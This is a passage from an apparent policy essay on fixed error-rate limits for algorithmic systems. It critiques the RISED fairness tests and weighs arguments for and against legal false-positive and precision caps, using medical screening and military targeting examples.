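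In hospital records of 99,492 diabetes cases, moving the cut-off changed the classification of up to 49% of patients. Bellibatlu and colleagues count this as a decisive failure, but it may partly reflect real uncertainty about those patients. The 0.262 gap between groups in the same data is much more worrying.

None of RISED's eight pass-or-fail tests limits false positives or false negatives, or sets a minimum area under the curve. Suppose a disease affects 2% of people in every group and has nothing to do with height. A model that gave everyone a score of about 2%, very slightly higher for taller people, could pass all eight tests on a large enough sample. It would be fast and stable, and would perform equally badly for every group. With a cut-off of 50%, it would miss every case. RISED is meant to supplement the usual accuracy figures, so a hospital would still need its own limits on missed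 cases and false alarms.

### Fixed limits, for and against

The best argument for a fixed limit is that an institution can fail to meet it. IDx-DR and Legion Health's AI had pass marks set in advance, while Doctronic's AI had none. A limit set by someone else also helps when the institution profits from its own errors, as Michigan's agency did. Bellibatlu and colleagues add that a pass or fail result is harder to obscure than a continuous score, and cite research in which companies fixed biased products after auditors publicly named the companies.

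The case against legal limits on error rates is strongest when one number has to cover every use. A law that capped the false positive rate at 1% would have allowed SKYNET, at 0.008%, and Lavender, at about 0.16% if its reported precision was correct. It would have banned breast screening by two Swedish radiologists, which had a rate of about 1.5%. A minimum precision of 50% would have stopped SKYNET, but it would still have allowed Lavender and banned the breast screening. Neither limit depends on what happens to the people flagged, who may be given a second mammogram or bombed.

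A limit can also be easy to meet on paper if the law doesn't specify the reference standard, as the Dutch results for IDx-DR showed. And a fixed limit gives a company no reason to improve its system once the system has passed, even if better ones have become common.

These objections are much weaker against a limit for one use. The FDA could discuss goals for IDx-DR because it knew the disease, the patients, the reference standard and what would happen after a referral. A general law can't contain thousands of such limits, but it could require each institution to set its own before testing, justify it by the harm each kind of error would cause, and publish it. Article 9 already requires the first of these steps. M-25-21 requires a named person to accept the risk, and requiring that person to write down the highest error rate they are accepting would be a small addition.
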